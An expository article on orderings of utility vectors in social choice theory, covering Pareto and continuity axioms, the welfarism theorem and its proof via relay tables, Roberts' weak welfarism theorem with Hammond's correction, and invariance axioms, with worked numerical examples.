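# Orderings of utility vectors: how they are characterised and used to prove results in social choice and mechanism design

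## Ranking lists of utilities: the objects, the axioms and the method

An ordering of utility vectors ranks lists of numbers. Each list describes one alternative, such as a tax law or a site for a new school, with one number per person measuring how well that person does under it. The subject belongs to social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy that studies how a group's judgments or decisions can be based on its members' interests. Social choice theorists have worked out which orderings satisfy which requirements, and they use these findings to prove other results. They reduce a question about rules for groups to a question about one ordering, answer it, and apply the answer to the original question.

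### The table

Suppose three people face three alternatives, a, b and c, with these utilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

A table that lists every person's utility for every alternative is called a profile. Each row lists one person's utilities for all the alternatives, and each column lists everyone's utilities for one alternative. The column is that alternative's utility vector, which is (1, 5, 9) for a, (4, 4, 4) for b and (2, 6, 6) for c. With n people, a utility vector is a point in n-dimensional Euclidean space, the set of all lists of n real numbers. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) also uses rows for people, while some of the literature uses columns.

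Utility here can mean happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, prefer the phrase "evaluation function", because an observer might equally use an index of each person's opportunities or basic goods. A utility vector leaves out everything else about the alternative, and the omitted information can matter. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, retells a parable by the economist Amartya Sen in which two people have utilities (10, 4) in one outcome and (8, 7) in another. In one version, the first person is rich, the second is poor, and a redistributive tax causes the move to (8, 7). In the other, the first person is a cheerful motorcyclist who falls into a ditch, and the second is a miserable pedestrian who enjoys the sight. Anyone who ranks outcomes by utility vectors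 alone and favours the tax must also favour the accident.

Sen meant this as an objection to ranking by utilities alone. One possible reply is that the table should leave out malicious pleasure, in which case the two stories no longer have the same numbers. The moral argument then takes place before any ordering is applied, and the mathematics starts from whatever table results.

### Two problems about the same table

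The older problem is to rank the alternatives for society as a whole. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure can turn the preferences of individuals into a social ordering, a question his 1951 book made famous. An ordering is a relation that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two alternatives x and y, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and the same is true of y and z, then it is also true of x and z. Two alternatives are tied if each is at least as good as the other. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x ranks strictly higher.

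Majority voting does not always produce an ordering. For example, suppose three alternatives have the utility vectors (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Persons 1 and 3 prefer the first to the second, persons 1 and 2 prefer the second to the third, and persons 2 and 3 prefer the third to the first. Each alternative loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority relation is cyclic.

Arrow's procedures use only the order in which each person ranks the alternatives. From the first table they would use the fact that person 3 ranks a above c and c above b, but not the size of the gaps or the fact that person 3 is better off than person 1 under a. Arrow imposed this restriction deliberately, following a consensus of the 1940s that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning, as Sen (1999) recalls in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. In 1970 Sen widened the input to the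 whole table of numbers and so defined a social welfare functional, a rule that assigns an ordering of the alternatives to each profile. Arrow's setting is a special case of Sen's (apart from preferences that no numbers can represent), because a theorist can add an invariance axiom, which requires the ranking to stay the same when utilities are transformed in a stated way. Theorists usually also assume that the functional is defined for every possible table.

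The second problem comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for people who may lie. Each person's row of the table is their type, and only they know it. Everyone reports a row, truthfully or not, and a social choice function picks one alternative for each reported profile. People may also receive or pay money. Under quasi-linear utility, a person's total utility is the value they put on the chosen alternative plus the money they receive (a charge counts as a negative receipt), so the numbers in the table are now in units of money.

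A social choice function f is implementable if some payments make truthful reporting best for each person, whatever the others report. In symbols, write t for a reported profile in which person i's row is the true one, s for a profile that differs from t only in that row, and pᵢ for the payment to person i. The requirement is that

tᵢ(f(t)) + pᵢ(t) ≥ tᵢ(f(s)) + pᵢ(s)

for every person i and every such t and s, where tᵢ(x) is the value that i truly puts on alternative x.

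Picking the alternative with the highest column sum passes this test if each person is paid the sum of what the others report for the chosen alternative. In the first table the column sums are 15, 12 and 14, so honest reports lead to a, and person 1's utility plus payment is 1 + 14 = 15. By lying, person 1 could change the choice to b, for a total of 4 + 8 = 12, or to c, for 2 + 12 = 14. Person 1's total is always the true column sum of the chosen alternative, and an honest report makes that sum as large as possible.

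The rule that picks the alternative whose worst-off person does best fails the test. The column minimums are 1, 4 and 2, so with honest reports the rule picks b. Now suppose that person 1's true row were (10, 20, 10), with the other two rows unchanged. The minimums become 5, 4 and 6, and the rule picks c. Let p be the payment to person 1 after the report (1, 4, 2), and q the payment after the report (10, 20, 10). Honesty is best for the first type only if 4 + p ≥ 2 + q, so q can exceed p by at most 2. Honesty is best for the second type only if 10 + q ≥ 20 + p, so q must exceed p by at least 10, and no payments satisfy both conditions.

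In the ranking problem, an observer already has the table and wants to judge it, whereas in the choice problem nobody has the whole table, and the designer must elicit it from people with an interest in misreporting. Mishra and Sen (Arunava Sen, not Amartya Sen) nevertheless show that a large class of implementable social choice functions, like a large class of social welfare functionals, reduces to an ordering of columns.

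### Four orderings of three lists

An ordering can rank utility vectors as well as alternatives. An ordering of utility vectors is called a social welfare ordering, a term d'Aspremont credits to Louis Gevers. Here are four of them, applied to the columns of the first table.

| Ordering | How it compares lists | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | by the total | (1, 5, 9) | (2, 6, 6) | (4, 4, 4) |
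| Minimum | by the lowest entry | (4, 4, 4) | (2, 6, 6) | (1, 5, 9) |
| Leximin | by the lowest entry, then the second lowest if these tie, and so on | (4, 4, 4) | (2, 6, 6) | (1, 5, 9) |
| Dictatorship of person 2 | by the second entry | (2, 6, 6) | (1, 5, 9) | (4, 4, 4) |

Each of the three lists comes first under some ordering. Ranking by the sum is the utilitarian ordering, which ignores how the total is distributed. The minimum and leximin go back to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. They agree in the table and differ only when the lowest entries are equal. Raising the first entry of (1, 5, 9) to 2, for example, gives (2, 5, 9), which the minimum ranks as equal to (2, 6, 6). Leximin then compares the second-lowest entries, 5 and 6, and ranks (2, 6, 6) higher.

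A single table is not enough to identify which ordering produced a ranking. If person 1 were the dictator, the ranking would match leximin's, because person 1 happens to have the lowest entry, or ties for it, in every column. If person 3 were the dictator, it would match the sum's. These orderings differ in how they rank all possible lists, and the axioms describe that behaviour.

### The basic axioms

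The Pareto axioms cover cases where nobody loses. Weak Pareto requires that a vector that is higher for everyone rank strictly higher, so (3, 5) must rank above (2, 4). It does not apply to (2, 5) and (2, 4), because person 1 gains nothing. Strong Pareto requires that a vector rank strictly higher if it is at least as high for everyone and higher for someone, so (2, 5) must rank above (2, 4). Ranking vectors by their minimum satisfies the weak axiom but fails the strong one, because these two vectors both have a lowest entry of 2 and therefore tie. A dictatorship also fails strong Pareto, since it ignores gains to anyone other than the dictator. A variant satisfies strong Pareto by breaking the first person's ties with a second person's utility, then a third's, and so on in a fixed order.

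Anonymity requires that a vector tie with every permutation of its entries, so (2, 7) must tie with (7, 2). The three vectors in the voting example are permutations of one another, so an anonymous ordering ranks them equal and cannot rank them in a cycle. Dictatorship violates anonymity, and so does a weighted sum that counts person 1 double, since it gives 11 to (2, 7) and 16 to (7, 2).

Continuity, the most technical of the basic axioms, requires that for any vector v, the set of vectors at least as good as v and the set of vectors at most as good as v both be closed. A set is closed if no sequence inside it converges to a point outside it. D'Aspremont and Gevers present the axiom as protection against small errors of measurement. Leximin violates it, so an error in the tenth decimal place could reverse a leximin ranking. For example, the lists (1.1, 2), (1.01, 2), (1.001, 2) and so on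 all rank above (1, 3), because their lowest entries are more than 1. But they converge to (1, 2), which ranks below (1, 3) because the lowest entries tie and 2 is less than 3.

Separability requires that people whose utility is the same in both vectors not affect how the two are ranked. For example, person 2 has 5 in both (3, 5) and (1, 5), so lowering that utility to 0 in both should not change the ranking. Ranking by the minimum violates this requirement, because (3, 5) beats (1, 5) but (3, 0) and (1, 0) tie, as person 2 is now the worst-off in both. Leximin satisfies separability, and in this example it breaks the tie at 0 by comparing 3 with 1. In practice, an observer who accepts separability need not worry much about exactly who belongs to the group, as long as it includes everyone with a stake.

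| | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Continuity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dictatorship | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Other orderings besides the utilitarian sum in the top row satisfy all five axioms in the table. One of them ranks lists by the sum of −e⁻ᵘ over all utilities u, where −e⁻ᵘ rises with u but ever more slowly. It ranks (4, 4, 4) first and (1, 5, 9) last, the reverse of the ranking by the plain sum. The two orderings also respond differently when a fixed amount is added to one person's utility in every list. If we add 10 to person 1's utility in all three lists, the new ordering puts (12, 6, 6) first, whereas the plain sum ranks the lists as before. The basic axioms therefore rule out some orderings, but singling out one usually also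 requires an invariance axiom.

### The method

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, gave an early full demonstration of the method. They derived an ordering of n-dimensional space from a social welfare functional, listed the properties it inherits, and characterised both utilitarianism and leximin with its help. Mishra and Sen later carried the approach over to social choice functions with payments. They list three steps and take a fourth in the proof of their main theorem.

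1. **Induce an ordering.** Start from the rule under study and use it to compare utility vectors. For a functional, u ranks at least as high as v if, in some table, the functional ranks an alternative with column u at least as high as an alternative with column v. For a social choice function, the comparison comes from which columns it picks. The labour lies in showing that two tables never give conflicting answers. For functionals this takes conditions such as Pareto indifference (two alternatives with the same utility vector rank as equal) and binary independence (the ranking of two alternatives depends only on their own two utility vectors). For social choice functions it takes neutrality, which means that the names of the alternatives do not matter to the rule.

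2. **Establish its properties.** Some carry over almost word for word: if the functional satisfies weak Pareto, so does the ordering. In the choice problem nobody has assumed anything about Pareto or continuity, and the properties have to come out of the incentives. Mishra and Sen derive weak Pareto, continuity and translation invariance, the last of which means that adding the same vector to two utility vectors leaves their ranking unchanged.

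3. **Apply a characterisation theorem.** Such a theorem identifies the ordering, or the family of orderings, that satisfies a given set of axioms. Weak Pareto, continuity and translation invariance, for instance, leave only the weighted sums, which multiply each person's utility by a fixed non-negative weight (not all of them zero) and add up.

4. **Translate back.** For a functional, the ranking of the alternatives in any table is the ranking of their columns, so the ordering determines the functional completely. A social choice function must pick a column that no other column beats. This leaves open which one it picks when several tie for the top.

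Suppose a functional handles every table and satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence, so that it induces an ordering of utility lists. If this ordering satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and translation invariance, then it must rank lists by the sum of their utilities, by a theorem that d'Aspremont and Gevers trace to work by John Milnor in 1954. These conditions are therefore enough to establish that the functional ranks a first, c second and b last in the first table.

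Step three may show that no ordering has all the properties from step two. In that case no rule satisfies the original conditions, and the procedure has proved an impossibility. Sen describes the search for a characterisation as "something of an exercise in brinkmanship". The theorist adds axioms until only one rule is left, and one more axiom could leave none. On this view, we should expect theorems that single out a rule to be close to theorems that rule out every rule, and the debate should be about whether the axioms are reasonable.

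### Why one ordering is easier to study

A functional assigns a ranking to each of infinitely many tables, and even three alternatives have 13 possible rankings once ties are allowed. Its axioms often link one table to another, so a direct proof has to build chains of tables by altering individual columns and rows. The single ordering, by contrast, compares two points at a time, and the size of the problem depends only on the number of people, not on the number of alternatives. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers compare the rankings for the separate tables to the spokes of a wheel and the single ordering to its hub.

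Points in space also have a geometry, which tables lack. With two people, the whole ordering can be drawn on a plane, with person 1's utility on one axis and person 2's on the other. Lists that tie under the sum form parallel lines sloping down at 45 degrees. Under the minimum they form L-shapes with their corners on the diagonal, and under a dictatorship they form lines parallel to the axis of the person who is not the dictator. Translation invariance means that the picture looks the same from every point, which is true of the lines but not of the L-shapes. Questions about rules for groups become questions about the shapes of sets, which mathematicians already have strong tools to answer. One such tool is the theorem that, at any boundary point of a convex set, some hyperplane (a flat surface, or a line when there are two people) touches the set there and has the whole set on one side.

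## Reducing a problem about many profiles to one ordering

A social welfare functional ranks the alternatives for every possible table, but its definition doesn't require those rankings to be related. It could rank by the sum of utilities in one table and by leximin in another. Pareto indifference and binary independence together rule this out. Pareto indifference constrains the ranking within each table, and binary independence links the rankings in different tables.

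### The welfarism theorem

Suppose there are at least three alternatives and the functional is defined for every table. The welfarism theorem states that the functional satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence if and only if there is a single social welfare ordering such that, in every table, x is at least as good as y exactly when x's utility vector ranks at least as high as y's. Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an alternative depends only on people's utilities.

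D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved the result for functionals that satisfy strong Pareto. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, weakened this assumption to Pareto indifference and named the theorem. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, later observed that the original proof used only Pareto indifference, although that proof left out some cases.

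The easier half of the theorem assumes that every ranking comes from one ordering of vectors. Two alternatives with the same vector then tie, because every vector ties with itself. The vectors of other alternatives don't affect how any two alternatives are ranked.

### Moving two vectors through a third alternative

The proof uses a property called strong neutrality. Suppose x and y have the vectors u and v in one table, while z and w have the vectors u and v in another. Strong neutrality requires the functional to rank x against y in the first table just as it ranks z against w in the second. The ranking of two alternatives therefore depends only on their vectors, not on which alternatives they are or what else is in the table.

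The most awkward case is the one in which the same two alternatives swap vectors. Suppose a has u and b has v in table 1, and the reverse holds in table 5. Three tables in between connect them, with c as a relay:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | u | v | anything |
| Table 2 | u | v | u |
| Table 3 | v | v | u |
| Table 4 | v | u | u |
| Table 5 | v | u | anything |

If a is at least as good as b in table 1, then b must be at least as good as a in table 5:

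1. Table 2 keeps the vectors of a and b, so by binary independence a is at least as good as b there too.
2. In table 2, a and c both have u. They tie by Pareto indifference, so c is at least as good as b.
3. Table 3 keeps the vectors of c and b, so c is still at least as good as b.
4. In table 3, a and b both have v and tie, so c is at least as good as a.
5. Table 4 keeps the vectors of c and a, so c is still at least as good as a.
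6. In table 4, b and c both have u and tie, so b is at least as good as a.
7. Table 5 keeps the vectors of a and b, so b is at least as good as a there.

Each step also works backwards, so strict rankings and ties carry over. The same seven steps, from the 2002 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers, connect any pair x and y to any other pair z and w. The relay can be any alternative except y and w. Table 2 then assigns u to x and the relay, and v to y; table 3 assigns u to the relay, and v to y and w; and table 4 assigns u to z and the relay, and v to w.

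The argument needs a third alternative as an intermediate step, and the functional must be defined on tables 2, 3 and 4, even if nobody expects them to occur in practice. With only two alternatives, a rule could put a above b unless their utility vectors are equal, in which case they tie. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference, and it satisfies binary independence trivially because there is only one pair. Yet it ranks (1, 2) above (2, 1) when a has (1, 2) and b has (2, 1), and reverses that ranking when a and b swap vectors.

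### Where the ordering comes from

The induced relation ranks u at least as high as v if, in some table, the functional ranks an alternative with vector u at least as high as one with vector v. By strong neutrality, any other table containing u and v gives the same ranking.

The relation is complete and transitive because the functional's ranking for each table is. For completeness, any two vectors u and v appear in some table where x has u and y has v. The ranking for that table is complete, so x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x, and the same holds for u and v.

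For transitivity, suppose u ranks at least as high as v, and v at least as high as w. These two comparisons may come from different tables, but some table contains all three vectors, with u belonging to x, v to y and w to z. By strong neutrality, x is at least as good as y in that table, and y is at least as good as z. The ranking of the table is transitive, so x is at least as good as z, and therefore u ranks at least as high as w.

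Majority voting shows why the three vectors must fit into one table. With only two alternatives, it satisfies both axioms and strong neutrality, and it always produces an ordering because two alternatives cannot form a cycle. But the relation it induces between vectors does cycle, as in the earlier example of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). With a third alternative, the cycle would appear inside a single table, so majority voting would no longer qualify as a functional.

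The ordering also inherits other properties of the functional, sometimes in a stronger form. For a functional, anonymity means that swapping two people's rows leaves the ranking of alternatives unchanged. Suppose x has the vector (2, 7) and y has (7, 2). Swapping the rows gives (7, 2) to x and (2, 7) to y, but by anonymity the ranking of x and y stays the same. So (2, 7) ranks at least as high as (7, 2) exactly when (7, 2) ranks at least as high as (2, 7). Since the ordering is complete, the two vectors tie. Any longer permutation is a series of such swaps, so every vector ties with all its permutations.

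### A rule that needs a different ordering for each table

The Borda rule is a voting method that breaks the link between tables. Each person gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it, and the rule ranks alternatives by their total points. Suppose two people face x with the vector (1, 2), y with (2, 1), and a third alternative z:

| Vector of z | Points for x | Points for y | Ranking of x and y |
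|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | x above y |
| (1.5, 0) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | y above x |
| (0, 0) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | tie |

The vectors of x and y stay the same, but their ranking depends on z, so the Borda rule violates binary independence. It does satisfy Pareto indifference, and within each table its ranking amounts to an ordering of the columns. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that Pareto indifference alone is equivalent to having such an ordering for each table separately. The Borda rule's orderings differ between tables. If we define a relation between vectors as before, (1, 2) ranks at least as high as (2, 1) because of the first row, and (2, 1) at least as high as (1, 2) because of the second. The two vectors are tied under this relation, so we can't use it to recover the rule's strict rankings.

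There is a case for letting z matter. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers a utilitarian who knows only how each person ranks the alternatives. Without information about the utility gaps, the utilitarian might treat every step in a person's ranking as equally large on average, and adding up these estimated utilities gives the Borda rule. z then supplies evidence about how much people care about x and y. But the theorem concerns an observer who already knows the utilities, for whom the estimates are a poor substitute. D'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. In every available division, person 1 gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. The Borda rule ranks first the division that gives person 1 the least, because two people gain from it and only one loses.

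### Dropping Pareto indifference

Binary independence can also hold without Pareto indifference. For example, a functional might rank alternatives by their lowest utility and break ties by how much forest each one preserves. Two alternatives with the same utility vector then need not tie, so no ordering of utility vectors can reproduce the full ranking. Ordering the vectors by lowest utility still gives the correct ranking of any two alternatives whose lowest utilities differ.

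In 1980 Kevin Roberts proposed a theorem for functionals like this, now known as the weak welfarism theorem. It replaces Pareto indifference with weak Pareto and a continuity condition. The conclusion is that there is a continuous function W of utility vectors, which rises whenever everyone's utility rises, such that

if W(u) > W(v), then an alternative with vector u ranks strictly above an alternative with vector v.

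The converse need not hold, because when W(u) = W(v) the functional may rank the two alternatives either way or as equal. This version matters because Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes weak Pareto but not Pareto indifference.

Under the weaker link, the same ordering can be compatible with different functionals, such as maximin and leximin. Maximin ranks alternatives by their lowest utility, and leximin differs only by breaking ties. For example, maximin ranks (2, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 6) equally, while leximin ranks (2, 6, 6) higher. The ordering by the minimum is therefore compatible with both functionals in Roberts's sense. Leximin also satisfies Pareto indifference, so by the welfarism theorem the leximin ordering reproduces all its rankings, including ties.

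Replacing leximin with the minimum loses some detail but gives a continuous ordering, which is easier to handle. The functional also loses strong Pareto and separability.

One might worry that many orderings would be compatible with the same functional. The ordering that ranks all vectors as equal, for instance, is compatible with every functional, because it never makes a strict comparison. But at most one compatible ordering is continuous and satisfies weak Pareto. Suppose there were two, and the first ranked u strictly above v while the second ranked them equal. Lower every entry of u slightly to get w. If the reduction is small enough, the first ordering still ranks w above v, by continuity. The second ranks v above w, because v ties with u and u beats w by weak Pareto. The functional would have to follow both, which is impossible. (If the two orderings ranked u and v in strictly opposite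 ways, the conflict would be immediate.)

If the functional itself is continuous, the weaker theorem is unnecessary, because Pareto indifference then follows from weak Pareto. When two alternatives have the same vector, weak Pareto implies that raising every entry for one of them by a small amount makes it rank higher. By continuity, it remains at least as good as the other as the amount shrinks to zero. The same argument works with the alternatives exchanged, so they tie.

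### The error in Roberts's theorem

Roberts's original continuity condition, called weak continuity, turned out to be too weak. It requires that we can always lower every entry in a table, by amounts as small as we like, without changing the ranking of the alternatives. The reductions may differ from one entry to another. Hammond (1996), in the first version of *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, proposed a correction, and the published version, Hammond (2021), in *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, contains a counterexample. It has two people, with utilities p and q, and ranks vectors by a number W:

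- If p + q ≤ 0, then W = p + q.
- If p + 2q and 2p + q are both positive, then W is 1 plus the smaller of the two.
- In all other cases, W = exp[(p + 2q)(2p + q) / (3(p + q))], which is greater than 0 and at most 1.

W rises whenever either person's utility rises, but it jumps at (0, 0). Compare these vectors, where t is any positive number:

| Vector | W |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (5, −4) | about 0.0025 |
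| (6, −3) | 1 |
| (t, t) | 1 + 3t |

The vector (0, 0) ranks no higher than (5, −4) or (6, −3), but (t, t) ranks above both for every positive t. No continuous function could represent these rankings, even in one direction. It would have to give (t, t) at least as high a value as (6, −3) for every positive t. By continuity, it would then give (0, 0) at least as high a value as (6, −3). But it must also give (0, 0) no higher a value than (5, −4), and (5, −4) a strictly lower value than (6, −3), where both people are better off.

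The example still satisfies weak continuity. Hammond shows how to lower every vector while preserving the ranking, but the reductions have to become tiny near the jump. For (t, t), his construction lowers the entries by at most t/2.

His repair, called pairwise continuity, sets a minimum size for the fall in x's entries. For any positive amounts ε, however small, there must be positive amounts δ that work for every table in the following sense. Whenever x ranks strictly above y in a table, some other table still ranks x strictly above y, with x's entries lower by more than δ and y's lower by less than ε. The theorem holds when this condition replaces weak continuity.

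The correction limits the theorem's uses only slightly. If adding the same number to everyone's utilities never changes the ranking, pairwise continuity follows, because we can subtract a constant between δ and ε from the whole table. According to Hammond's working paper *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (2020), this covers five of the six kinds of invariance that Roberts considered. The sixth allows only multiplying all utilities by a common positive number. If all utilities are positive, the theorem still holds in this case, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, but it appears not to apply when utilities can change sign.

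### Fewer tables

The assumption that the functional handles every table is strong, and many critics would prefer to start with only the table that describes the actual world. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, note that with a single table, Pareto indifference alone gives a welfarist ranking, since the ranking doesn't have to be consistent with rankings for other tables. But this result can be trivial. If all the columns differ, Pareto indifference never applies, so a functional could ignore utilities and rank the alternatives alphabetically, and some ordering of vectors would still match its ranking.

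An intermediate approach keeps people's preferences fixed but allows every set of utility numbers that represents them. This requires enough variety among the alternatives. Suppose they include different ways of dividing a good among people who each care only about their own share. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), we choose two divisions such that person 1 gets less and person 2 gets more in the first than in the second. If each person has at least three possible levels of satisfaction, we can fit any three vectors into one table this way. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that this is enough for completeness and transitivity, provided the functional satisfies strong neutrality. They assume strong neutrality directly here because their derivation of it from the two axioms uses the full range of tables.

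Economists often want preferences to vary only within limits. For example, if everyone wants more for themselves, no one can get higher utility from a smaller bundle. Bordes and colleagues prove that the welfarism theorem can still hold under such limits. They apply the ordinary theorem within each set of three alternatives to which any utilities can be assigned, then use chains of overlapping sets to extend the result from one pair of alternatives to another. Some pairs belong to no such set, because one person's preference between them never varies. For such a pair, a and b, there must be a third alternative c that can have the same utility vector as a while a and b keep theirs, so that c can replace a.

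### More facts

The usual theorem does not fully capture what it means to ignore facts other than utility. Each alternative has a fixed description, which might include whether there is a free press, so we cannot test whether changing that description would change the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues therefore let the facts vary along with the utilities. For every alternative, a profile in their setting lists social facts, such as the presence of democratic institutions, and facts about each person, such as length of life or a propensity to work hard.

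They also weaken binary independence, so that two alternatives must keep their ranking from one profile to another only if both their utilities and the other facts about them stay the same. This axiom alone allows the other facts to affect the ranking, but combined with Pareto indifference and an unrestricted domain, it implies that they do not. The proof is short with four alternatives. Let x and y have the utility vectors u and v, and let z and w have the same vectors but different facts. By Pareto indifference, x ties with z and y ties with w, so x ranks against y as z ranks against w. Now suppose the facts for x and y change to match those for z and w, and nothing about z and w changes. By binary independence, z and w keep their ranking. By Pareto indifference, x and y still rank as z and w do, so their ranking is the same as before their facts changed. A longer version of the argument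 covers three alternatives.

The result depends on allowing every combination of facts and utilities. A counterexample by Blackorby and colleagues has two people and four alternatives, and the only fact besides utilities is whether person 1 is fat or thin. They allow only two patterns of facts, and person 1's build under each alternative differs between the two. Binary independence therefore does not link the rankings under one pattern to those under the other. The functional can rank by the sum of utilities under one pattern and by the higher utility plus three times the lower under the other, without violating either axiom.

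Blackorby and colleagues allow every combination of utilities, though they acknowledge that a severe disability may limit how well someone's life can go. They argue that the profiles are meant to test a principle, and that unlikely cases can do this. Roberts is more cautious. If the description of an alternative already says that someone has an adequate level of well-being, we cannot then assign that person any utility we like. Allowing every combination is therefore plausible only if the descriptions are loose enough to leave the utilities open.

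### Rights and other facts

Sen treats axioms of this kind as constraints on information that exclude considerations of liberty and the "historical" theories of rights associated with Marx and Robert Nozick. On a historical theory, whether people are entitled to their property depends on how they came to own it. Two alternatives could have the same utility vector even though one of them rests on theft, and Pareto indifference would rank them as equal. Strong neutrality goes further, requiring the same verdict on the redistributive tax and the motorcycle accident in Sen's parable because the utilities are the same. Writers on rights have also criticised binary independence. Many of them prefer to describe rights with games, which specify what each person may do as well as what results.

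The main defence of Pareto indifference comes from the philosopher Robert Goodin. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) present his principle that one alternative can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise society might make "empty gestures" that help nobody and may harm some people. This defence needs an account of well-being broad enough to include autonomy, liberty and good relationships, so that a loss of liberty usually lowers someone's utility. Sen objects that oppressed people may learn to want little, in which case their losses would not be counted. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept this objection to measures based on actual desires, and ask for an account based on what people would want if informed and autonomous.

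Another reply is that the numbers need not be utilities. The proof requires only that each alternative has one number per person, so d'Aspremont and Gevers call the property "formal welfarism". The theorem therefore applies unchanged to an index of opportunities. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the other axioms harder to defend. If x scores higher than y on everyone's index of opportunities, weak Pareto applied to the index ranks x above y, even if everyone prefers y. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that an observer who respects free choice might defer to people's preferences in such a case, for example by removing alternatives that everyone likes less than some other before the ranking starts. It is also hard to see how one number per person could capture a theft several generations ago, unless the observer had already decided how much it mattered.

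Those who reject Pareto indifference still have to say how to weigh utility against other facts, and Roberts shows that this is difficult. Suppose a rule adds 3 points to the sum of utilities for any alternative without coercion. An uncoerced alternative with a sum of 10 then beats a coerced one with a sum of 12, by 13 to 12. If we double every utility, the coerced alternative wins by 24 to 23. When the unit of utility is arbitrary, the ranking should not depend on it, so we cannot use this rule.

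Roberts finds that even if both levels and differences of utility can be compared between people, facts other than utilities can affect the ranking only by settling it regardless of utilities or by changing how much each person's utility counts. With comparisons of levels alone, for instance, we could judge coercive alternatives by their worst-off person and free ones by their median person. This favours freedom when people's utilities are unequal, but if everyone is equally well off within each alternative, coercion doesn't affect the ranking.

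## Choosing the invariance axiom

The welfarism theorem replaces a functional with a single ordering of utility vectors but does not determine which one. The sum, the minimum and a dictatorship all qualify. To narrow the choice, theorists ask which features of the utility numbers carry information about people and which come only from the scale. With temperature, for example, the number 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F, so that ratio comes only from the scale. The rise from 10°C to 20°C, however, is twice the rise from 10°C to 15°C in Fahrenheit too, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. An invariance axiom requires that the ranking of alternatives not depend on features that a change of scale would alter.

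### From comparisons to transformations

A theorist first decides which statements about a table are meaningful. Two tables that agree on all these statements count as equivalent, and the functional must rank the alternatives the same way in both.

Suppose x has the utility vector (1, 6) and y has (3, 3), and we can say only who is better off than whom, both within and across alternatives. Replacing x's vector with (1, 4) changes none of these comparisons. The replacement takes 1 to 1, 3 to 3 and 6 to 4, which preserves their order, so an increasing function converts the old entries into the new ones. Conversely, applying the same increasing function to every entry never changes who is better off than whom. Comparing levels between people therefore corresponds to invariance under common increasing transformations.

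If we cannot compare people's utilities at all, as in Arrow's case, each row can be transformed by its own increasing function. D'Aspremont and Gevers link this case to the view that a utility function is only shorthand for a person's choices, so any numbers that reproduce those choices will do.

Now suppose ratios between gaps are meaningful. In the first table, the gap between 1 and 3 is two-fifths of the gap between 1 and 6. If 1 becomes 12 and 6 becomes 22, then 3 must become 16 to preserve this ratio. The conversion is 10 + 2u, which changes the origin and unit, and the same reasoning applies to any table. If we know only which of two gaps is larger, slightly more transformations are allowed. For example, the utilities 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 5 put the gaps in the same order, but no change of origin and unit turns one list into the other.

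### The main axioms

In this table, aᵢ, bᵢ and φᵢ may differ between people, while a, b and φ are the same for everyone. The multipliers are positive and the functions φ are increasing.

| Permitted change | Formula | Meaningful comparisons | (1, 6) and (3, 3) can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate increasing transformations | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Each person's own levels | (1, 60) and (2, 50) |
| Separate origins and units | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | Ratios of one person's gains and losses | (11, 12) and (13, 6) |
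| Separate origins, common unit | aᵢ + buᵢ | Ratios of gains and losses, including between people | (12, 12) and (16, 6) |
| Separate translation | aᵢ + uᵢ | Exact sizes of gains and losses | (11, 6) and (13, 3) |
| Common increasing transformation | φ(uᵢ) | Levels, including between people | (1, 4) and (3, 3) |
| Common origin and unit | a + buᵢ | Levels, and ratios of all gaps | (12, 22) and (16, 16) |
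| Common translation | a + uᵢ | Levels, and exact sizes of all gaps | (11, 16) and (13, 13) |
| Separate rescaling | bᵢuᵢ | Ratios of one person's utilities | (10, 6) and (30, 3) |
| Common rescaling | buᵢ | Ratios of all utilities | (2, 12) and (6, 6) |

For an ordering of vectors, invariance under separate translation is the axiom already introduced as translation invariance.

An invariance axiom that allows each person's utility its own origin and unit fits utilities derived from choices between lotteries, because in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory those choices fix a person's utilities except for the origin and unit. It is disputed whether these utilities measure anything more than a ranking of lotteries. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, revisits the debate in which Sen denied that these utilities could support Harsanyi's argument for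 utilitarianism.

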